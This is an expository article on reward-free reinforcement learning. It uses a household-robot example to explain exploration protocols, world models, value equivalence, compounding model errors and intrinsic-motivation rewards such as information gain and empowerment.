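# Reward-free reinforcement learning in unknown domains, compared with learning from rewards

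## Reinforcement learning with and without a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Usually, the program receives a number after each action, called the reward, and learns to maximise the total. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the program first explores its surroundings without rewards and records how they respond. It receives a goal only afterwards, and must then work out how to behave well from what it has already learned.

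Reward-free exploration is attractive partly because it can reduce how much experience an agent has to collect. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers often revise a reward repeatedly until the system behaves as they want. With ordinary methods, each revision can mean collecting new experience, whereas a single round of exploration without a reward might serve every version. The drawback is that an agent exploring without a goal cannot concentrate on the parts of the world that will matter once it has one.

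### The basic vocabulary

A household robot on its first day in a flat can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The agent is the program that chooses the robot's movements, and the environment is the flat. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the room the robot is in. An action is a move the robot can make, such as pushing a door or wiping a surface. An episode is one run of fixed length from the charging dock in the hall, after which the robot returns to the dock and starts again.

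The kitchen has an open archway from the dining room and a door off the hall, which sticks and opens on eight pushes in ten. Probabilities like this make up the dynamics, which specify how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. The task reward, also called extrinsic reward, scores the robot on the job people want done, such as one point for every step it spends wiping the kitchen counter. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode if it follows a given policy. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Learning is reward-aware when the task reward is available from the start and can guide the agent's exploration.

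### The Markov decision process and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. In the version that Jin and colleagues use it has five parts, $(S, A, H, P, r)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.
- $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities are the dynamics.
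- $r_h(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also requires that the agent can see which state it is in. A real robot with one camera often cannot, and this causes much of the difficulty in practical work.

Write $V_h^*(s)$ for the best expected total that any policy can achieve from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards. The Bellman optimality equation ties each such value to the values one step later:

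$$V_h^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[\, r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in S} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^*(s') \Big], \qquad V_{H+1}^*(s) = 0.$$

In words: for each action, take the immediate reward, add the average value of wherever the action may lead, and keep the best action. Since nothing is left to earn after the last step, one can start at the end of the episode and work backwards. (To get the value of one fixed policy, replace the maximum with the action that the policy picks.)

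Suppose the robot's episode has three steps and begins in the hall. The robot can wipe twice if it is in the kitchen at step 2, so that state is worth 2. If it is still in the hall at step 2, it can push the door once more and then wipe at most once, so that state is worth 0.8. Pushing the door at step 1 is therefore worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 1.76$. Going through the dining room always works but leaves time for only one wipe, so it is worth 1, and the robot should push the door instead.

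The owner now changes the job to watering the plants in the dining room, at one point per step. Walking to the dining room is worth 2 and pushing the kitchen door only 1, so the best first move changes. The door still sticks as often as before, because the new job changes $r$ but not $P$. A robot that had already measured $P$ could therefore compute the new policy without taking another step.

### Exploring first and receiving the reward later

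Jin and colleagues turn this into a protocol with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs $K$ episodes without receiving any reward. Before each episode, it chooses a policy and the environment draws a starting state. At every step, the agent acts and observes the next state. It ends the phase with a dataset of states and actions.

In the planning phase, the agent stops interacting with the environment. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed, and must compute a policy from the dataset alone. The policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This guarantee must hold for all reward functions simultaneously, so that people can keep supplying new ones, even ones chosen based on earlier results, without the agent collecting more data. Success is measured by the sample complexity $K$, the number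 of episodes the agent needs.

A reward might be anywhere in the flat, so the dataset has to cover every part of the environment that some policy could reach with non-negligible probability. Jin and colleagues allow the agent to ignore the rest. If even the best policy for reaching a certain cupboard gets there only once in a million episodes, no reward inside it can change the expected total by much. Their algorithm learns a set of policies that together reach all the states that matter, then runs those policies to collect data. It uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities, and passes these estimates and the given reward to a standard planner.

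The protocol makes several assumptions. The agent knows the states, the actions and the episode length beforehand, as Ridel and Cohen (2026) state explicitly in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The reward, when it comes, is a complete function that assigns a number to every state and action. The agent is also told when exploration ends and the task begins. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) object to this last assumption in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. An agent that runs for years gets no such signal, and would have to keep learning things it has no present use for while it pursues the rewards it already has.

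Ridel and Cohen also describe a milder variant, reward-agnostic exploration. The agent again sees no rewards while it explores, but it knows that the eventual reward will come from a limited class, fixed in advance. With that knowledge, it needs considerably less exploration.

### What "reward-free" refers to

Researchers use "reward-free" for at least four different things, and the differences affect which conclusions a result can support. The two-phase protocol is the most demanding of them because its guarantee must cover every possible later goal. Even there, "reward-free" means only that the algorithm explores without the task reward. During the exploration phase, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues creates its own rewards. It picks one state and one time step, assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method on that reward, and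 moves on to the next state.

A second group of researchers uses "reward-free" to mean exploration driven only by intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes from its own experience, such as its error in predicting what came next. For example, *CIG* (2026) places its agent in what it calls a reward-free decision process and has it construct an intrinsic reward to learn the unknown dynamics. The agent maximizes a reward throughout, but that reward does not measure success at a task. Researchers usually support such methods with experiments rather than a guarantee that the data will suffice for any goal.

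Definitions of reward-free exploration differ in how strictly they exclude the task reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any method that ignores extrinsic reward when selecting exploratory actions. The survey excludes methods that add a novelty bonus to the task reward, which seems right. But it includes a very common rule under which the agent usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one. Although the random actions ignore reward, the agent uses reward to estimate which action is best. The survey's definition therefore covers only how exploratory actions are chosen, and an agent that meets it may still be learning from the task reward. In the strict sense, reward-free learning requires that the agent neither see nor use a task reward until the learning phase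 is over.

Some recent experiments isolate the task reward from exploration instead of removing it entirely. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards by the world models they produce. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. The task reward can train a separate reward predictor and a separate task policy for evaluation, but it cannot change the world model or the policy that explores. This separation is probably enough for judging whether exploration without a goal yields a useful model.

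Meinert and colleagues loosen the requirement differently. They call a learning signal reward-independent if it does not depend on the reward for the objective that the knowledge later serves. A robot could earn points for wiping counters and still meet this definition when it learns how the dining-room window opens, as long as it earns no points for that. This definition suits long-lived agents better than a total ban on rewards does, but it makes a claim of reward-independence harder to check, since one has to know which rewards were active during learning and what the designer had built in.

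The third use concerns recorded data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from stored sequences of states and actions without reward labels, and asks which methods can use them to learn a policy for a task specified later. The agent does no exploring. If the recordings never show anyone going through a certain door, it cannot try the door, so coverage depends on luck or somebody else's foresight. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) cites Jin and colleagues for "reward-free RL" but includes expert demonstrations and human preferences among its sources of learning. A demonstration shows the agent what somebody wanted done, which is the information that the two-phase protocol withholds.

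*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) uses "reward-free" in a different sense, for methods that tune language models directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The best-known of these, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), implicitly optimizes the same reward objective as the methods it replaces, so training has a goal from the first step.

### Unknown dynamics and unknown goals

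"Unknown domain" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent doesn't know how its environment works, what is worth achieving there, or both.

Engineers who steer a rocket to a chosen orbit know both the equations of motion and the target. Optimal control deals with problems of this kind and, as Sobal and colleagues note, commonly assumes that the dynamics are known. A robot hand learning to handle a Rubik's cube has a clear goal but unknown dynamics, because nobody can write down exactly how the fingers and the cube will behave. Sobal and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI spent the equivalent of 100 years of real-time experience on such a skill. A traveller with a complete railway timetable and no destination knows the dynamics but not the goal. Exploring would be wasteful, so the sensible thing is to wait for a destination and then plan.

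Reward-free exploration was made for agents that know neither their environment nor their reward, such as a household robot with no floor plan and no assigned chore. Ridel and Cohen name robotic control, scientific experimentation and personalized medicine as fields where the reward may be unknown or ill-defined during data collection.

An unknown goal is a different problem from an ill-defined one, though. An owner who has not yet chosen between wiping the counter and watering the plants will eventually choose, and can then state the reward exactly. An owner who wants the flat to feel welcoming may never be able to write down a function $r$ that captures it. Wiping and watering are well-specified tasks because someone can score success correctly, in advance and without excessive effort or expense. The two-phase protocol helps when the owner can state the goal, but only later. If nobody can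 state it, the planning phase has no reward to work with, however good the data are.

### From curiosity research to the 2020 formalization

Learning without rewards was observed in animals before algorithms were designed to do it. Meinert and colleagues cite experiments on latent learning, reviewed by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats first wandered through a maze without food. Once food appeared, they improved abruptly and soon performed nearly as well as rats that had found food there from the beginning. They had already learned the layout, although their behaviour had not shown it.

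Amin and colleagues trace the use of internal incentives in computing back to Douglas Lenat, whose 1976 program used a notion of "interestingness" to encourage new mathematical concepts and hypotheses. In 1989 Scott and Markovitch built DIDO, a learner that explored unknown domains by seeking experiences that would reduce its uncertainty about outcomes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should receive reward where its model of the world predicts badly, and that this reward should fall as the predictions improve. Another version from the same year rewarded improvement in the predictions, so that the agent would not waste time on things it could never learn to predict. In toy environments with over 100 states, this version cut learning time by about an order of magnitude compared with random search.

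None of this work established how much exploration is enough. R-max, an algorithm from 2002, visits the whole environment when run without a reward, as Jin and colleagues observe, but it needs far more episodes than necessary. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) already had the two stages, one without rewards and one with them, but it set no limit on how long the agent could explore in the first. Jin and colleagues set out to minimize the length of that stage, and in 2020 they proved how many episodes suffice to prepare an agent for any reward.

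## Learning what the world is like and learning what to do

Jin and colleagues could promise a good policy for any later reward because the dynamics of a Markov decision process do not depend on reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) also separates dynamics from reward for agents that face many tasks. Each task has its own reward function, but all the tasks share the environment's transition probabilities.

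### Occupancy and expected reward

The occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. To calculate it, one starts from the initial state and works forwards:

$$d_{h+1}^\pi(s',a') = \pi_{h+1}(a' \mid s') \sum_{s,a} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

The formula contains the policy and the dynamics, but no reward. Reward enters only at the end, when one multiplies each occupancy by what that state and action are worth and adds up the results:

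$$V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) also write value as a product of visit probabilities and rewards.

Under one policy, the household robot pushes the kitchen door until it opens and then wipes the counter. It wipes at step 2 with probability 0.8 and at step 3 with probability 0.96, so it wipes 1.76 times per episode on average. At one point per wipe, the policy's value is 1.76, which matches the earlier calculation from the Bellman equation. Doubling the points per wipe doubles the value but doesn't change the occupancy. If the owner gives points for watering plants instead, the policy earns nothing, because the robot never enters the dining room.

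The dynamics determine which occupancies an agent can achieve, and the reward determines which of them is best. Some methods, such as successor features, store summaries of occupancy directly. Others store the dynamics and work out what to do once a reward is specified.

### What an agent loses by keeping only values

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and can take one of two actions, after which the episode ends. The actions lead to three rooms with these probabilities:

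| | Workshop | Store | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If reaching the workshop earns one point and the other rooms earn nothing, action 1 is worth 0.7 and action 2 is worth 0.4. If only the stairwell earns a point, action 1 is worth 0.1 and action 2 is worth 0.5. An agent that has stored the whole table can calculate these values for either reward or for a combination of the two. If the workshop earns one point and the stairwell earns two, for instance, action 1 is worth 0.9 and action 2 is worth 1.4.

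Now suppose the agent learned from the workshop reward and kept only the two values, 0.7 and 0.4. It can infer that action 1 misses the workshop three times in ten and action 2 six times in ten, but not where each action leads instead. The chance of reaching the stairwell could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 for action 1 and from 0 to 0.6 for action 2, so either action might be better for getting there. An agent that kept only the policy "take action 1" would have even less information.

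Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly, while model-based methods estimate the dynamics and plan with the estimate. Model-based learning is not always reward-free. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that in model-based reinforcement learning, a world model often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. To make the model serve a later goal, researchers have to train the transition function without the reward and add the reward afterwards.

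### Agents that can achieve many goals contain a world model

The corridor shows that knowing the dynamics is enough to handle new rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents must learn the dynamics to achieve a wide enough range of goals. Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover the transition probabilities from it, to within a bounded error. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal representation of it.

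The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the probabilities stay constant and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the true state, and its policy is deterministic. A goal names states or actions that the agent must reach immediately, at the next step or eventually. One can string such goals together, or offer several strings as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest string. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. The estimate $\hat P$ recovered from the policy then satisfies

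$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose a door opens on eight pushes in ten, and an agent handles goals up to depth 101 but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. The agent's policy still determines, to within 0.08, the probability that a push opens the door.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the robot might be told to push the door ten times, returning to the hall after each push. It succeeds if it beeps first and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it flashes a light first and the door opens more than $k$ times. It has to make the same ten pushes either way, so it can only choose which outcome to bet on, and it should choose the more likely one. At $k=7$ it should flash, because the door opens more than seven times with probability 0.68. At $k=8$ it should switch to beeping, because the door opens at most eight times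 with probability 0.62. The value of $k$ at which it switches is the median number of openings. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues subtracts one half from this value and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.75. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 80 and the estimate is 0.795. The robot's first action for each $k$ is enough to find the switch, so it never has to push the door. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which increases the error.

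The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for every single-step goal without placing any bounds on the transition probabilities. In the corridor, such an agent would choose action 1 for the workshop whether the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.07 and 0.04, so its choice shows which action is more likely to succeed but not how likely either is.

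Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Across ten agents for each amount of data, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least data and shallowest goals to 0.031 with the most data and deep goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's worst-case condition, but the procedure still worked on average. Deeper goals helped little when data were scarce. With 500 steps of experience, raising the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

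The probabilities of the 20 possible outcomes of an action sum to one, so they average 0.05. If the mean error covers all outcomes, as Richens and colleagues describe it, a table filled with zeros would score 0.05. An error of 0.031 is better than that, but not by much. The agents were also model-based from the start, although the procedure used only their policies. The experiment therefore confirms that one can extract a model from behaviour, but does not test whether a model-free learner would acquire one.

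Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents". Their theorem does show that the finished policy must contain a model of the environment's dynamics, but it doesn't rule out model-free training. An agent rewarded on thousands of different tasks could meet the theorem's condition without any reward-free exploration, and its policy would then contain the model. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. It gives reward-free learning more limited support, because an agent that must serve many long-range goals will need the dynamics in some form, so effort spent on learning them is not wasted.

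*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent may act randomly, provided its failure rate is below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between the two alternatives and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The new proof offers only two alternatives, such as the door opening $r$ times in a row or staying shut $s$ times in a row, instead of a separate one for every possible order of successes and failures. The error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

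The result also holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if all states look identical to it, because the goals still refer to true states. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it satisfies the goal, possibly without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and may fail if slow success counts for less. A robot with one camera will usually get goals it can check with that camera, and will have to achieve them in reasonable time, so the extension offers little assurance about such a robot.

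### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Recovering the door's probability of sticking from the robot's policy requires watching the robot pursue many different goals. With only one goal, the robot might always reach the kitchen through the dining room, and it could then predict everything it will ever see without any estimate of how often the door sticks.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts the observations that would follow from any actions. An agent model predicts the agent's actions from its observations. A joint model predicts the sequence of actions and observations that occurs when a particular agent acts in a particular environment. Planning for a new reward requires an environment model, because the new reward will usually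 call for actions that the agent has not taken before.

An example from the same work shows how much of the environment a joint model can leave out. The environment contains one hidden bit. One action redraws the bit by tossing a fair coin, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. An agent that keeps leaving the bit alone accumulates evidence and can reach infinitely many degrees of confidence, so a full environment model needs infinitely many states. Suppose instead that a simple controller redraws the bit, leaves it alone once or twice, and redraws it again. Evidence never builds up for long, and a joint model with five states predicts everything that happens. An environment model restricted to the actions this controller takes needs the same five states plus a sixth for actions without data.

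A compact model learned from one policy's experience may therefore reflect that policy's behavior as much as the world. It can fit the data perfectly and still be useless for the next task. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point with a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value. The bound has one term for errors in the model and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data.

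The main qualification to this separation is that an agent's estimate of the dynamics can depend on reward, even though the true dynamics do not. The estimate depends on the data, the data depend on the policy, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the policy depends on the reward. Exploring for coverage is an attempt to remove this dependence. Withholding the reward is not enough, because an agent that ignores reward and stays in one corner of the flat learns only about that corner.

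### What a limited model should represent

Even good data leave open what a model should represent, because a model of finite size cannot reproduce everything equally well. A robot's camera, for example, records both the pattern of the wallpaper and the position of the door. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model should use its capacity for whatever affects the values used in planning.

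Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which applies one step of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy $\pi$ to any function $v$ that assigns a value to each state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy picks, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if the operator gives the same results under both.

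A false model of the corridor can pass this test. In one such model, action 1 leads to the workshop with probability 0.7 and to the store with probability 0.3, while action 2 leads to them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so neither action ever leads to the stairwell. When only the workshop has value, this model is value equivalent to the truth and leads to the right choice. If only the stairwell earns a point, the model gives both actions a value of zero.

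Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the test shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the perfect one remains. In the corridor, two functions are enough. A model with correct values for the workshop and the stairwell must give action 1 a probability of 0.7 of leading to the workshop and 0.1 of leading to the stairwell, which leaves 0.2 for the store. Richens and colleagues start from the agent's behavior instead, and find that competence at enough different goals is also enough to identify the dynamics. In both results, a full model is necessary because the agent may have to achieve many different things.

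A full model can be wasteful or even harmful when its purpose is narrow. Engineers usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues show that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence on a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart, using data from random actions. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when model capacity was tightly limited. The data collection ignored the reward, but the evaluation used each environment's standard task, so the advantage comes from knowing what the model will be used for.

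MuZero, a DeepMind system that achieved superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, is the best-known case of this approach. It learns to predict only the quantities that matter for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restricts the test to the value functions of actual policies, and finds that several models can then support optimal planning while ignoring many aspects of the environment. MuZero's training objective approximately enforces this condition. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that objectives of this family, as researchers normally use them, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

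When there is one known reward, value equivalence is a strong argument against trying to learn everything. The argument no longer holds when nobody has chosen the reward, because the designer cannot tell which details are safe to drop. Reward-agnostic exploration falls between these two cases. A model can leave out the wallpaper if the owner will only ever ask for cleaning or watering, but not if the next request might be to match the wallpaper's colour.

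### How small prediction errors compound

A world model usually predicts one step at a time. To look further ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. Lobel and Parr calculate that if the model puts one per cent of the probability on the wrong next states at every step, the predicted and true distributions over states overlap by at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. This minimum is about 90 per cent after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred.

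The effect on value can be large. If $\epsilon$ is the total absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, and the reward is known exactly, Lobel and Parr's bound on the error in a policy's value is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

One per cent of misplaced probability corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.02$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the bound is about 50. An older version of the result, the simulation lemma, allows an error of 99, which is nearly the full range of possible values. The new bound cannot be improved, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose an agent earns one point at every step forever, but its model predicts a one per cent chance per step of falling into a state without rewards. The true value is 100, and the model's estimate is about 50. A policy that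 is optimal in the faulty model can be worse than the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound.

These are worst cases, and much depends on the environment. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a version for models whose states are points in a continuous space. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the largest one-step error, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. After $K$ steps the error is at most

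$$\epsilon_1 \left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}\right).$$

If $L$ is 1, the error after twenty steps is at most 20 times the one-step error. If $L$ is 1.2, it is at most about 187 times. If $L$ is 0.9, it never exceeds ten times, however far ahead the planner looks. Two models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how far ahead their predictions are useful.

A small experiment suggests that judging a reward-free model by its one-step prediction error alone can mislead in practice too. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a world model that predicts compressed camera images of a point moving between two rooms, and compared three trained versions of it. Their one-step errors, relative to a predictor that assumes nothing moves, were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116. The more accurate versions did better on nearby goals, but for goals 100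 frames ahead the success rates were 80, 14 and 26 per cent respectively, so the least accurate version did best. Compounding errors alone would not explain this, since the most accurate version would then be expected to do best. Each version came from a single training run in one very simple environment, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Planners can limit the damage by combining several models, treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, and looking only a short way ahead. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), such methods help but "none eliminates the problem". An agent that already has a goal and can keep interacting can also try its plan, see where the predictions fail, and collect more data there. In the two-phase protocol, however, the agent must finish collecting data before it learns which predictions its plan will depend on.

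## What an agent pursues when no task is set

An agent that collects data before it has a goal still needs a way to choose its actions. In a small environment, it can practise reaching every state in turn, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does. A robot with a camera can receive far too many different images for that, so most practical agents follow an intrinsic reward instead. Keller and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into three families by what they measure: the agent's predictions, the spread of the states it has visited, or how reliably its choices produce different outcomes.

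Two objects in the household robot's flat show the differences. A screen in the hall shows a fresh flip of a fair coin at every step. A sealed box in the dining room holds a card marked heads or tails, and the robot has no idea which. Before looking at either, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about each, the amount in a fair coin flip. Opening the box removes that uncertainty for good, but watching a flip leaves the robot just as unsure about the next one.

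### Prediction error and disagreement

The simplest curiosity reward is the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what happened:

$$r_t = \lVert f(\phi_t, a_t) - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi_t$ is a list of numbers describing the state at step $t$, and $f$ is the learned model. The model cannot get better at predicting the screen, so this reward never fades. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction of any flip is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Opening the box gives a reward of 0.25 only once, so a robot that maximises prediction error will settle in front of the screen.

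In the noisy-TV problem, agents become "transfixed by random images on a TV screen", as Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) put it in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*. Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward agents for improving their predictions avoids this problem.

Random network distillation instead has the agent predict the numbers that a second neural network, with fixed random weights, computes from each observation. The agent earns reward when its predictions are wrong. The numbers for a given image never change, so the robot quickly learns to predict them for heads and tails and stops getting reward from the screen. A screen full of static could keep producing reward much longer, since almost every image would be new.

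Another remedy is to train $K$ models and reward the agent where they disagree:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(\phi_t,a_t) - \bar f(\phi_t,a_t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is their average prediction. If each model estimates the coin's odds from its own $n$ flips, the disagreement is about $0.25/n$, which comes to 0.0025 after a hundred flips. At the box, models that start with different guesses go on disagreeing until the robot opens it. But if all of them start by predicting 0.5, they agree perfectly about a card that none of them has seen, and the box pays nothing. The method needs models that differ wherever the agent is ignorant, and random starting weights don't guarantee this.

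### Information gain

Disagreement among models is a rough estimate of a quantity with an exact definition. Suppose the agent holds a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a probability $w_\nu$. Its overall prediction for a percept $e$, meaning whatever it observes next, is the weighted average $\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$. The information gain from $e$ is the resulting fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

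$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e).$$

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with working demonstrations of several idealised agents, derives the gain an agent should expect before it looks. It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far each hypothesis's predictions lie from the overall prediction. An action is informative when the hypotheses disagree about its result. Rearranging the formula separates ignorance from noise:

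$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)}_{\text{uncertainty about the percept}} = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{expected noise}}.$$

The equation is $1 = 0 + 1$ for a screen that the robot knows to be fair, and $1 = 1 + 0$ for the box.

The robot can learn from the screen while it is unsure of the coin's odds. Suppose it thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land heads. It then expects heads with probability 0.75, so its uncertainty about the next flip is 0.81 bits. Half a bit of that is noise, which leaves an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. The first tails rules out the trick coin, and the expected gain drops to zero. In total, the robot cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its initial beliefs, which is one bit here, whereas its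 total prediction error can grow without limit.

### State entropy

An agent can also ignore its predictions and try to visit everything equally often. If $p(s)$ is the share of its time that it spends in state $s$, the entropy of its visits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log p(s),$$

which is highest when the agent divides its time evenly. In a flat with 16 places to stand, the maximum is 4 bits.

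A single coin does little harm here. If the robot can see it from only one of the 16 places, that place counts as two states, and dividing time evenly among the states gives the screen 2/17 of the robot's time instead of 1/16. But a screen with ten coins has 1,024 possible patterns, and an even division over all 1,039 states would keep the robot in front of it about 99 per cent of the time. The open box with its card gets no special weight, because it is just one more state to visit.

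Counting visits to each camera image doesn't work, because an agent hardly ever sees the same image twice. Methods such as active pre-training (APT) instead measure the distance from a state to its nearest neighbours among the states already visited. A large distance suggests that the agent has rarely visited that region. This distance depends on the numbers that describe the state, so a description full of irrelevant detail can bring back the ten-coin problem.

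### Empowerment and distinguishable skills

Empowerment measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s).$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the agent's action $A$ reveals about the next state $S'$, and the maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its available actions. If the robot can either push the kitchen door or wait, and a push always opens the door, the maximum is 1 bit. It falls to 0.62 bits because the door opens on only eight pushes in ten. For the coin screen, the maximum is zero because no action affects the flips.

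The box example shows that empowerment measures control rather than knowledge. The robot can open the lid or leave it shut, which is one bit of control whether or not there is a card inside. If it cannot close the lid again, opening the box removes that choice, so a robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to leave it shut. Empowerment is also hard to calculate at the start of learning, because the calculation requires transition probabilities that the agent does not yet know. When Lidayan and colleagues calculate it from recorded play, they treat the results of untried actions as uniformly random. Unfamiliar states then appear to offer little control, so an agent that followed the same rule could avoid them.

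Skill discovery applies the idea to whole stretches of behaviour. At the start of an episode the agent draws a label $z$ at random and acts according to a policy that depends on it. A classifier $q$ then tries to work out the label from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With eight equally likely labels, the agent earns 3 bits in a state that fully identifies the label and nothing in a state where the classifier can do no better than chance. Watching the coin flips earns nothing, since they carry no information about the label. But the eight skills could simply be standing on eight different spots on the hall carpet. The classifier would tell them apart perfectly, so the reward would be at its maximum and the robot would have no incentive to try the kitchen door.

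### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

The definition of information gain doesn't settle whether an agent that maximises it will come to understand an environment it knows almost nothing about. Laurent Orseau posed this question in its most general form in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-maximiser, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes. AIXI needs somebody to supply rewards, and it can stop exploring too soon. Once it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain, it keeps to what it knows, and in some environments it then falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount forever. Orseau's agent uses the same hypotheses without the reward, so its only aim is to explore its world.

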